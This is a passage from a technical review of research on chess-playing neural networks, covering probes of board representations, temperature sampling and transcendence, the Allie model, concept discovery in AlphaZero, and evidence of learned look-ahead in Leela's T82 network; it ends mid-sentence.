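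Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse after move 150 as evidence that the models lack an abstract board representation that works at any game length. A simpler possible cause is that their GPT-2 architecture learns a separate vector for each place in the token sequence, and the vectors beyond the training length get no training. They also trained 24 models with the Llama architecture, which encodes a token's place differently. Some of these kept making legal moves after move 150, especially those trained with the legal-move objective, but the Llama models were easier to attack overall.

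The legal-move objective did help when models were trained on random games, which don't teach good play under either objective. For models trained on 10 million random games, games against the simpler attack lasted 81 moves on average with the legal-move objective and 52 with next-token prediction.

### What the added board loss changes

The added loss made the board much easier to read from the activations. For the next-token Lichess model, the probe's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 99.99%, measured over occupied squares and empty squares where the probe reported a piece. But the share of legal moves in ordinary games stayed at about 99.8%. The attack succeeded somewhat less often against the Lichess model and slightly more often against the Stockfish model.

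Another attack chose White's moves to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. It increased the probe's errors but was often less effective than random play at causing illegal moves. When it caused an illegal move in the Lichess model trained with the board loss, that move was legal on the probe's board in only 2.3% of cases. In nearly all the other cases, the board in the activations was accurate enough to rule out the move, but the model still played it.

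Karvonen's experiments seem to contradict this, because deleting a piece from Chess-GPT's activations changed its moves. The choice of layer may explain the difference. In the 8-layer Chess-GPT, edits to a single middle layer succeeded about twice as often as edits to the last layer. Balogh and Jelasity attached their probe to the last layer, where the model has almost finished computing its output. At that point, a model trained with the added loss can compute a board for the probe without using it to choose the move. A board loss on a middle layer might affect legality more, because later layers could then use the board to choose the move.

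### Averaging out the mistakes of human players

A model trained on human games learns to predict mistakes as well as good moves, so one might expect it to play no better than its best teachers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that it can. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on the PGN characters of Lichess games, using only players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 or up to 1500. (They call these models ChessFormer, but they have no connection with the Chessformer that reads square tokens.)

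The argument begins with k players, where player i makes move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y | x). If each player contributes equally to the data in every position, the model that minimizes the next-move loss is their average,

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Moves sampled from the average of the players' move distributions earn the average of the players' expected rewards, which can't exceed the best player's. The model can do better only if it departs from the distribution it learned.

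Lowering the sampling temperature τ is one way to do this. Temperature sampling usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, and as τ approaches 0 the model becomes nearly certain to play its most likely move.

Suppose that each of five players finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that none of the others makes. Averaging their choices gives 40% to the best move and 12% to each of the five mistakes. At τ = 1, the model is right 40% of the time, as often as each player. At τ = 0.5, the probabilities are squared to 0.16 for the best move and 0.0144 for each mistake, and after rescaling the model is right 69% of the time. As τ approaches 0, this approaches 100%. Lowering τ works like a majority vote, which the best move wins because the votes for bad moves are divided.

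The vote fails when players share a mistake. If all five play the same tempting capture 60% of the time, the capture also averages 60%, and a model at low temperature always plays it. The model does worse than any of the players, who avoid the capture 40% of the time.

The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of τ = 0.001. The ratings come from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues calibrated against Maia bots on Lichess. Differences between these opponents and the human players could affect the comparison with the training ratings, but they can't explain why the same model played better at a lower temperature.

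The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 in some. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's best move from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until making one serious blunder that other players seldom make.

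The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who does. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, the moves of the players rated up to 1500 were less varied than those in the other two datasets. But these positions were mostly in openings and endgames, and the variety of moves doesn't show whether the players made the same mistakes.

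All three models ended up near 1500, so network size or the PGN input could also have set a limit. That seems less likely because Junkin and Nathanson's PGN model, which was the same size but learned from Stockfish's games as White, was rated 2000 when playing White. The ratings come from different opponents, but a gap that large suggests that the quality of the training games matters a lot.

### How far human games can take a model: Allie

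Allie, the move-string model of Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, learned from 91 million blitz games by players of all levels. It takes the players' ratings as input, so it doesn't have to average strong and weak players together. Two learned vectors represent ratings of 500 and 3000, and Allie mixes them in proportion for ratings in between, so a rating of 2000 is 40% of the first and 60% of the second.

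Zhang, Jacob and colleagues built Allie from a GPT-2 language model, giving it a new vocabulary of chess moves. The move Allie rated most likely was legal in virtually every position from human games and in 99.9% of positions from random games. It was legal in 96.6% of random-game positions with the king in check, where few moves are legal. Allie's value head was trained to predict results from game outcomes alone, and its predictions correlated with the outcomes about as well as Stockfish's evaluations did, though Allie received the players' ratings and Stockfish did not.

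Allie and Maia then played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table gives their estimated ratings in games against players rated around 2500. The Maia entry combines nine networks trained on players of different strengths, using the one closest to the opponent's rating.

| System | Input | Search | Rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | Board with history | None | 2138 |
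| Allie, sampling at τ = 1 | Moves | None | 2136 |
| Allie, most likely move | Moves | None | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 simulations per move | Moves | MCTS | 2318 |
| Allie, simulations in proportion to predicted thinking time | Moves | MCTS | 2528 |

The second and third rows show the effect of temperature at a high level of play. Against these opponents, both versions of Allie received a rating of about 2500 as input, and they differed only in whether they sampled a move or played the most likely one. Playing the most likely move added 124 points, but Allie was still well below the players it was imitating. Some of these players' moves depend on calculating several moves ahead, and choosing the most likely move can't make up for calculation the network can't reproduce.

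Allie closed the gap by adding search. Its adaptive version sets the number of simulations by multiplying the thinking time it predicts for a human by a constant, so it searches more in positions where people would think for longer. It averages 50 simulations per move. The network learned only from human games, so those games contain enough information to guide a search to grandmaster strength.

Maia and the sampling version of Allie both learned from human moves, and they have almost the same rating on Lichess, although Maia reads the board and Allie reads moves. Ruoss and colleagues' searchless transformer, which has 270 million parameters and learned from Stockfish's scores, reached 2895 against humans there. These results suggest that without search, a network's strength depends more on whether it learns from human moves or engine scores than on whether it reads moves or the board.

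The comparison is rough. Maia is a much smaller network than Allie, and its training data stop at players rated around 1900, so a larger network given the board might have beaten Allie. The searchless transformer evaluates every legal move and uses Stockfish to help finish won games. Its rating also comes from games against a broader range of opponents. Still, the gap of more than 600 points between it and the best searchless version of Allie is large compared with most effects researchers have measured for these details.

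### Reinforcement learning after human games

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) changes the training signal partway through but keeps the input as a sequence of moves. Its models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first learned to predict moves in human games. They then trained on chess puzzles, where the goal is to find the correct move rather than the one a person would play.

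Between these stages, the researchers taught the models to write out a small search of possible continuations, using only chess moves, before answering. A pretrained model with 200 million parameters generated several lines of play for each puzzle. The researchers arranged these lines as a tree, wrote it out as a sequence of moves, and added the best continuation as the answer.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model makes eight attempts at each puzzle. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if every move of the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then subtracts the puzzle's average reward from the reward for each attempt. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes receive +0.75 and the failures −0.25, before rescaling. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the rewards provide no training signal for that puzzle.

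Reinforcement learning depends heavily on what the model learned from human games. A model that solves a puzzle 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. In the study, a lower loss on human games strongly predicted better puzzle performance after reinforcement learning, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of computing to devote to reinforcement learning was 5% with a small budget and 32% with a larger one.

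Reinforcement learning consistently raised the share of puzzles that the models solved on a single attempt. The share solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed for the larger models, and sometimes fell. One possible explanation is that the training simply concentrates probability on moves that the model already preferred, as a lower temperature would. The study tested this by checking whether the new move probabilities were a fixed power of the old ones,

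π_RL(a | s) ∝ π_SFT(a | s)^α

where π_SFT and π_RL are the probabilities of move a in position s before and after reinforcement learning. An α above 1 corresponds to a lower temperature, with α = 1/τ. The fitted α rose during training, so the probabilities did become more concentrated on average. But the formula fitted only moderately well, and the best α varied widely between positions.

Reinforcement learning could change which move was most likely, which lowering the temperature cannot do. On easy puzzles, it mainly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. In other hard positions, it made an incorrect top move even more likely, which helps explain why the results over 16 attempts did not improve.

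The models also considered more alternatives at each step in the lines they wrote and proposed better moves for both sides, but they didn't look further ahead and still had trouble with continuations longer than five moves.

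## Which human chess concepts were found in AlphaZero?

McGrath and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts, such as king safety and mobility. AlphaZero learned only through self-play, so it couldn't have picked these up by imitation, as a model trained on human games could. If they appear in its network, then the rules of chess and the goal of winning are enough to produce them.

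### The network and its training

The network passes the 119 input planes described earlier through 20 residual blocks. Block l computes

zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹))

where zˡ⁻¹ is the output of the previous block, gˡ applies two convolutions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each block therefore starts from what it receives and adds to it. Its output has 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations in all. The policy and value heads read the output of the last block. Because each convolution reaches only neighbouring squares, information about a bishop on a1 needs several blocks to reach h8.

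McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps, each on 4,096 positions drawn from the latest million positions of self-play. Every 1,000 steps, self-play switched to the newest version of the network. To keep the games varied, AlphaZero chose its moves partly at random for the first 30 plies and mixed noise into the policy head's probabilities. It resigned once its expected score fell to 5%, except in a fifth of games, which it played to the end.

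### Turning a concept into a number

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, the bishop-pair concept returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts come from Stockfish 8, an older version of the Stockfish engine whose hand-written formula adds up terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features. They wrote 116 more themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

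For each concept, they trained a linear probe on the output of each block at many stages of training. The probe predicts the concept's value as ĉ = w·z + b, with the weights w and b chosen to minimize

(1/N) Σ (ĉ − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

over N positions. The first part measures the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the 16,384 activations. For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function turns the weighted sum into a probability.

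The score for numerical concepts is

r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. An r² of 0.75 means that the typical error is half as large as it would be if the probe always predicted the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0, which turns 90% correct into 0.8.

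The test positions came from human games in the ChessBase archive. Every version of the network received the same positions, so a change in a probe's score must come from a change in the network.

Two controls help interpret the scores. The first is the same kind of probe trained on the raw input. A network can't add information about a position that its input lacks, so a higher score inside the network means that its computation has made the concept easier to read. The second is a set of probes trained to predict random numbers. These scored zero everywhere, so the concept probes weren't succeeding by fitting arbitrary targets. In the 2022 journal version, McGrath and colleagues also point to the untrained network as a baseline. For many concepts, probes on that network scored low too.

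### What appears, when and where

Early in training, probes could hardly predict Stockfish 8's total score, which combines all the terms of its formula. The probes' r² began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, it was above 0.75 from the tenth block onwards, and it levelled off at around 128,000 steps. Probes began to predict many other concepts at around 32,000 steps. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results.

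In the trained network, scores for most concepts rise over the first blocks and level off by about the tenth. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later blocks either select moves or compute things missing from their list of concepts. The probes therefore reveal much less about the second half of the network than about the first.

One exception is the threat of checkmate, meaning that the opponent could give mate next move if the player to move did nothing about it. It becomes more readable all the way through the network. To detect such a threat, the network has to take account of the opponent's possible moves, and McGrath and colleagues see this as at least one move of look-ahead without search. Familiar patterns, such as a queen close to an exposed king, could account for part of the score. (Later work on Leela tests for longer look-ahead.)

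Two of Stockfish's terms show the opposite pattern. Its threats term adds up attacks on pieces, and its imbalance term adjusts the value of material for the combination of pieces on the board. In well-trained networks, a linear probe reads both terms best in an early block and much less well in later ones, so a study of only the last layer would have missed them. The network may use them to compute something else and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

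McGrath and colleagues also decomposed the activations without specifying concepts in advance. Their method, non-negative matrix factorization, describes each square's 256 numbers as a sum of 36 recurring patterns that can be displayed on a board. One pattern in the first block marks squares that the player's pieces can reach by moving up to three squares in one diagonal direction. Later blocks extend the range. A pattern in the third block seems to count the opposing pieces that can move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. Most patterns in the later blocks remain unexplained.

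### When Black's queen can be taken

McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors of the probe that predicted Stockfish's total score from the tenth block of the fully trained network. They took the worst 0.05% of its predictions, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

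Suppose Black has just captured White's queen with its own and White can recapture. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board, so it treats White as a queen down. This does little harm, because Stockfish's search follows captures until the exchange is over before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, and the value head then has to judge the position as it stands. Training therefore rewards the network for taking the recapture into account.

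The probe was trained to predict the value of Stockfish's formula from AlphaZero's activations, and it apparently errs in these positions because the activations reflect the coming recapture. A high score would have hidden this. Twelve positions are a small sample, though McGrath and colleagues say this was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they examined.

### Which concepts predict the value head's output

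A concept can be readable from the activations without having much to do with the network's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried to predict the value head's output v directly from the concepts,

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

where c is now a list of concept values, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1, the range of v. They first used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

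They then used six of Stockfish's broader terms, rescaled to make their weights comparable. Material dominated early in training. King safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only after about 32,000 steps, when many concepts also became more readable. Imbalance contributed almost nothing, which fits its disappearance from the later blocks.

The two versions of the paper differ on the earliest training steps. The preprint dates the use of material to step 16,000 and reports that space, a measure of how much territory a player controls, emerged late. The journal version, which averages over three training runs, reports small but statistically significant weights for both material and space at step 2,000. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility become significant only after step 8,000. In both versions, material mattered most at first.

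The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, reached a similar view by using games to compare versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he had seen the other results. The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000, and Kramnik attributed this to a better grasp of material. He thought that the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in judging king safety, and that by 128,000 the network was much better at telling which attacks would succeed.

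Standard opening moves appeared in the same period. For roughly the first 25,000 steps, the policy head gave similar probabilities to all 20 possible first moves. It then adopted 1.e4 and 1.d4 within about 30,000 steps. The moves a network settled on depended partly on chance. After 3.Bb5 in the Ruy Lopez, two fully trained networks gave 3...a6 a probability of more than 85%, while two others gave 3...Nf6 at least 88%. Grandmasters consider the two replies about equally good. Networks trained by self-play can apparently learn similar concepts and still choose different moves.

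### What the probes can't settle

McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show only correlation. A probe for king safety might be detecting something that correlates with king safety in human games, such as the number of attacking pieces left on the board. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out if the two are also correlated in those positions.

Changing one concept while keeping the others fixed would be a better test, but it is often impossible. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, moving it out of danger exposes the king to check. Another option is to change the network's activations, as Karvonen did with Chess-GPT. McGrath and colleagues did not run such a test, and they warn that it may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use and make its later computations meaningless.

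The penalty on the probe's weights can also keep a score below 1 even when the network has all the information. Suppose the network marks a queen that can be captured with an activation on the queen's square. The probe needs a weight for every square to read this mark wherever it might appear, but the penalty favours a probe that covers only the squares where queens are most often in danger. Concepts involving pawns had some of the lowest scores, possibly because pawns are numerous and spread over many squares.

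The difference between the players' piece counts shows how strong this effect can be. It is a weighted sum of the input planes, so a probe without the penalty could compute it exactly from the raw input. The penalized probe could predict it only from the activations of a trained network, and did better in deeper blocks. For a concept like this, a rising score means that the network has concentrated information from across the input into a few activations, not that it has learned to compute something difficult.

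A low score can also mean that AlphaZero and Stockfish evaluate the same concept differently. Stockfish's threats term includes the weight Stockfish gives each threat, so AlphaZero's activations could encode every threat on the board and still predict the term badly.

### Linking concepts to behaviour in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of whether a network can use a concept. They studied an AlphaZero agent trained on Hex, in which two players take turns filling cells to connect opposite sides of the board. One of the nine concepts they tested is the bridge, two pieces that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces.

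For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern for the probes. As a control, they trained probes on boards with the cells rearranged in a fixed way, which keeps the information but destroys the geometry of the game. They also built 100 positions per concept in which the agent wins only if it responds correctly. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and the agent loses unless it fills the other.

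By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. It was less reliable with dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them, and still wasted moves on them in about 25% of the tests. Probes also detected dead cells less well than most other patterns. A wasted move isn't penalized in self-play if the agent still wins, so training does little to teach the concept.

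Behaviour began to improve before the probe scores did. The full agent passed the tests earlier in training than its policy head alone, which suggests that search found the winning replies first and the network then learned them from the search results. The full agent can therefore pass a test even if the network doesn't represent the concept, because search can find a winning reply by trying out moves.

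In a Hex network, probes detected a bridge or other pattern best in the last layers when it was enough to win at once, and in the middle layers when it was useful but not yet decisive. Lovering and colleagues see a similar division in AlphaZero's chess network, where probes detect check best in late layers and material imbalance best in early ones. They suggest that concepts with immediate consequences appear later because they feed more directly into the choice of a move, or because they depend on the whole board and so need more layers.

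The link between representation and behaviour remains indirect. Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether the agent plays the wrong move in the positions where a probe misses the pattern. All of their tests also require the agent to stop an opponent who is about to complete a winning chain, which could explain some of the successes.

### Searching for concepts that humans lack

Probes for known concepts can't find ideas that people have never had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), adds detail on the results.

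They started from the plans that AlphaZero's search considers. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search rated as clearly worse. They then looked for a direction v in the activations that separates the two,

minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse one. If AlphaZero chooses a plan because it makes some feature of the position stronger, v should point towards that feature. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. (As printed, the problem has the trivial solution v = 0, so the actual calculation presumably required a gap between the two sides.)

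Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In the last block before the two heads, the inequalities held in 92% of new cases for strategic themes such as open files, and in 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Schut and colleagues also shifted the activations towards the vectors for strategic themes while testing AlphaZero's policy head on puzzles with those themes. This could increase the number of puzzles solved, especially with the vectors that had fitted new cases best. The experiment provides some of the causal evidence that the earlier probes lacked, although it used a different method and different concepts.

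The search for new concepts used positions from AlphaZero's own games in which the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves. AlphaZero probably learned the concepts behind these moves late in training. Two filters then reduced the number of candidate concepts.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each candidate, Schut and colleagues collected positions that fitted its vector. They then looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained this earlier version, the student, on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

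The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original list.

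Activations from AlphaZero's games also varied in more independent directions than those from human games (8,269 versus 7,857 in the last block), although the inputs did not. Schut and colleagues take this as a hint that AlphaZero has knowledge humans lack. But the network had trained on positions from its own games, so its activations might vary more on such positions even if those positions contain no new ideas.

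### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, without a description of the concepts. They spent two hours solving the first set and an hour studying AlphaZero's analysis of it, then two hours on a new set for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's written comments didn't show faulty reasoning. The results are anonymous.

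| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the analysis and 47% afterwards. Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played it to g5, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated it to e3. In one line of the analysis, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stands better only because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept at first and two of four afterwards.

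Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness with a bishop is a familiar idea. They say the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines it with the queen sacrifice. The grandmasters also found a quarter of AlphaZero's moves before any teaching, so they could find at least some of the ideas on their own. The novelty filter compares activations from two sets of games and doesn't test what the best players know.

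In the journal version, Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because with eight gains, three ties and two losses, it can't be below about 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The improvement would probably still be statistically significant, but much less clearly.

The researchers call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants, and they mention two other possible explanations for the gain. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although puzzles were assigned to the two sets at random. The analysis may also have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange-looking moves in general. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions could have tested the second explanation, but the study made that kind of comparison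 only for the student networks.

The scoring also counts only AlphaZero's move as correct, even when others are just as good. In one endgame, AlphaZero forced a draw by playing a pawn to g4. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves also kept the draw without risk and gave a human opponent the chance to go wrong. In self-play, AlphaZero always faces an equally strong opponent, so its training does little to reward moves that invite mistakes.

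## Do networks given the board look ahead within a single pass?

The policy head of Leela's T82 network solves most of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles in a single pass per move, although many of them depend on a later move. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4.

A network could find the knight move by looking ahead, computing the line up to the rook move. It could also have learned that knight sacrifices next to a cornered king often work, without representing the rook move. Both methods produce the same answer, so puzzle scores can't show which one the network used. The threats of mate that McGrath and colleagues read from AlphaZero's activations could also come from either method.

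### Puzzles that a small network gets wrong

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for the rook move inside T82, a transformer with one token per square and 15 layers of 24 attention heads. Its policy head scores each move from the final activations of two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands. They guessed that information about later moves would also be stored on those moves' squares. They planned to give T82 altered positions, which have no game history, so they first fine-tuned it to ignore earlier positions. The fine-tuning didn't make it weaker.

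They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles with solutions of at least three plies (a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up). To remove puzzles that simple patterns can solve, they dropped any puzzle where a small Leela network with 390,000 parameters gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They also required T82 to give each of the solver's moves at least 50%, since a network that fails a puzzle may be following some other line. The small network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the follow-up was predictable.

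About 22,500 puzzles passed these filters. They are the positions where look-ahead is most likely, so the results don't show how often T82 looks ahead in ordinary play. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece.

### Activation patching

Activation patching measures whether a network's output depends on the information stored in one place in the network. It needs two slightly different positions, so Jenner and colleagues altered each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They chose a change that lowered T82's probability for the solution to below 10% but hardly affected the small network, so the change mattered for a reason that the small network missed.

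They then ran T82 on the original puzzle, but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered position. If the solution's probability falls, that square's activations held information the choice depended on. They measured the fall in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and repeated this for every square and layer.

In the early layers, the altered square has the largest effect because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move dominates because the policy head reads the move's score from it. In the middle layers, the landing square of the follow-up becomes important. In the example, this is h4, where nothing happens until White's second move. Patching the follow-up's square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also took the largest effect among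 the remaining squares in each puzzle, which averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

The landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but they point out that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and that suppressing the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the first move look worse.

### How the follow-up affects the first move

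If the network uses information on h4 to choose a move to g6, some part of it must move that information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time, and head L12H12, in layer 12, had by far the largest effect. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of the 64 squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that controls how much information the first move's landing square receives from the follow-up move's landing square.

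Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. T82 computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, so such a large effect from one of them is hard to explain unless that weight carries specific information.

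Another experiment tested whether T82 works out what the follow-up would achieve. In 78 of its 360 heads, attention resembles the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the follow-up puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack. Jenner and colleagues blocked this flow in puzzles with solutions longer than three plies, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the flow from a random square, had little effect. The effect therefore depends on which piece will stand on the square, which counts against the idea that the network merely marks the square as important.

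They also trained a probe to find the follow-up's landing square t₃ from that of the first move, t₁:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here h_y holds the activations for square y, and training adjusts only U, V and c. The formula scores every square by how well its activations match those of the first move's square, much as an attention head does. After layer 12, the probe chose the right square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The 92% applies to puzzles that T82 solves and in which the reply is predictable, so it does not measure how well the network looks ahead in games generally. A second probe then predicts the square the piece starts from.

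The effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing the others, so the head may be specialized for sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line per puzzle. They distinguish look-ahead from search, which would compare several lines.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

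Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests on T82 to solutions of five and seven plies, which include the solver's third and fourth moves. He sorted the puzzles by which plies land on the same square. In the pattern 11223, the first two plies land on one square, the next two on a second and the last on a third, as when a player sacrifices twice and then plays the decisive move.

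The landing square of the solver's third move mattered a lot in 11223, moderately in 11234 and hardly at all in 11233. The effect of the second move's landing square followed the same order in the corresponding three-ply patterns, 112, 123 and 122. The seven-ply puzzles followed it less clearly for the fourth move. Cruz concludes that T82 probably uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances. Head L12H12 also carried information back from the solver's third and fourth moves. However, some patterns don't fit Cruz's hypothesis. In 12334, the head carried information mainly from the second move, but the hypothesis predicted the third.

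Probes predicted later moves less accurately. For the solver's fourth move, they did only slightly better than on a random network, so seven plies seems to be about the limit. Probes could also predict the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had little effect. The network apparently represents the replies but uses them less directly, or in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect.

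To test whether T82 looks ahead along alternative lines, Cruz searched more than 4 million puzzles for positions in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Only 609 met all his conditions. Patching the landing square of one first move made the other more likely. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often made the other line's first move more likely too, so later moves in both lines can influence the choice.

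Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines, but it doesn't show that the network compares them. The probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so weakening one move makes the others more likely even if the network scores each separately. Cruz also says he can't tell whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. It is hard to explain through memorized positions why the network reuses the same head across different squares and distances, but the network could still be matching a general pattern for sacrifices that lead to an attack.

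### Correct moves that later layers override

A network can look ahead and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied T82 with a logit lens, which treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps between them, and passed the result to the policy head to get move probabilities after every layer.

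The resulting players get stronger with depth, but unevenly. In a tournament, the policy was rated 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 after layer 14, the last layer (numbering starts at 0). The most probable move can also change several times. In one puzzle, Black mates by giving up a knight on g3 and then playing a rook to h6. The knight move led at layer 6 with 27%. At layers 9 and 10, the top move was a queen check that loses the queen. At layer 12, it was the rook move, with 52%, although that move works only after the sacrifice. The final output gave the knight move 88%.

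In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten, the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The filters select hard puzzles, so forgetting is rarer in an ordinary sample. The network fails about 1,140 of the 10,000 puzzles of Ruoss and colleagues, and the published percentages imply that roughly 450 of those are forgotten. Forgetting also appeared in other Leela networks of different sizes.

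An intermediate layer could have found the right move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on forgotten puzzles. The results resembled those for solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes found the follow-up move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. They also examined cases where patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. Setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero displaced that move from first place in 29.9% of these cases, compared with 9.8% for zeroing the head's other weights. Look-ahead therefore helped produce at least some of the forgotten solutions, though the tests don't establish that it produced most of them.

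In many forgotten puzzles, the network seems to have had a promising candidate move but not an established win. At layer 13, the median probability of the correct move was only 26%. At the start of the puzzle, the value head gave an average probability of 22% for a win and 36% for a loss. After the correct first move, it put the chance of a win at 76%.

### A preference for safe moves

The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected a learned preference for safety. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change concepts from Stockfish 8's formula,

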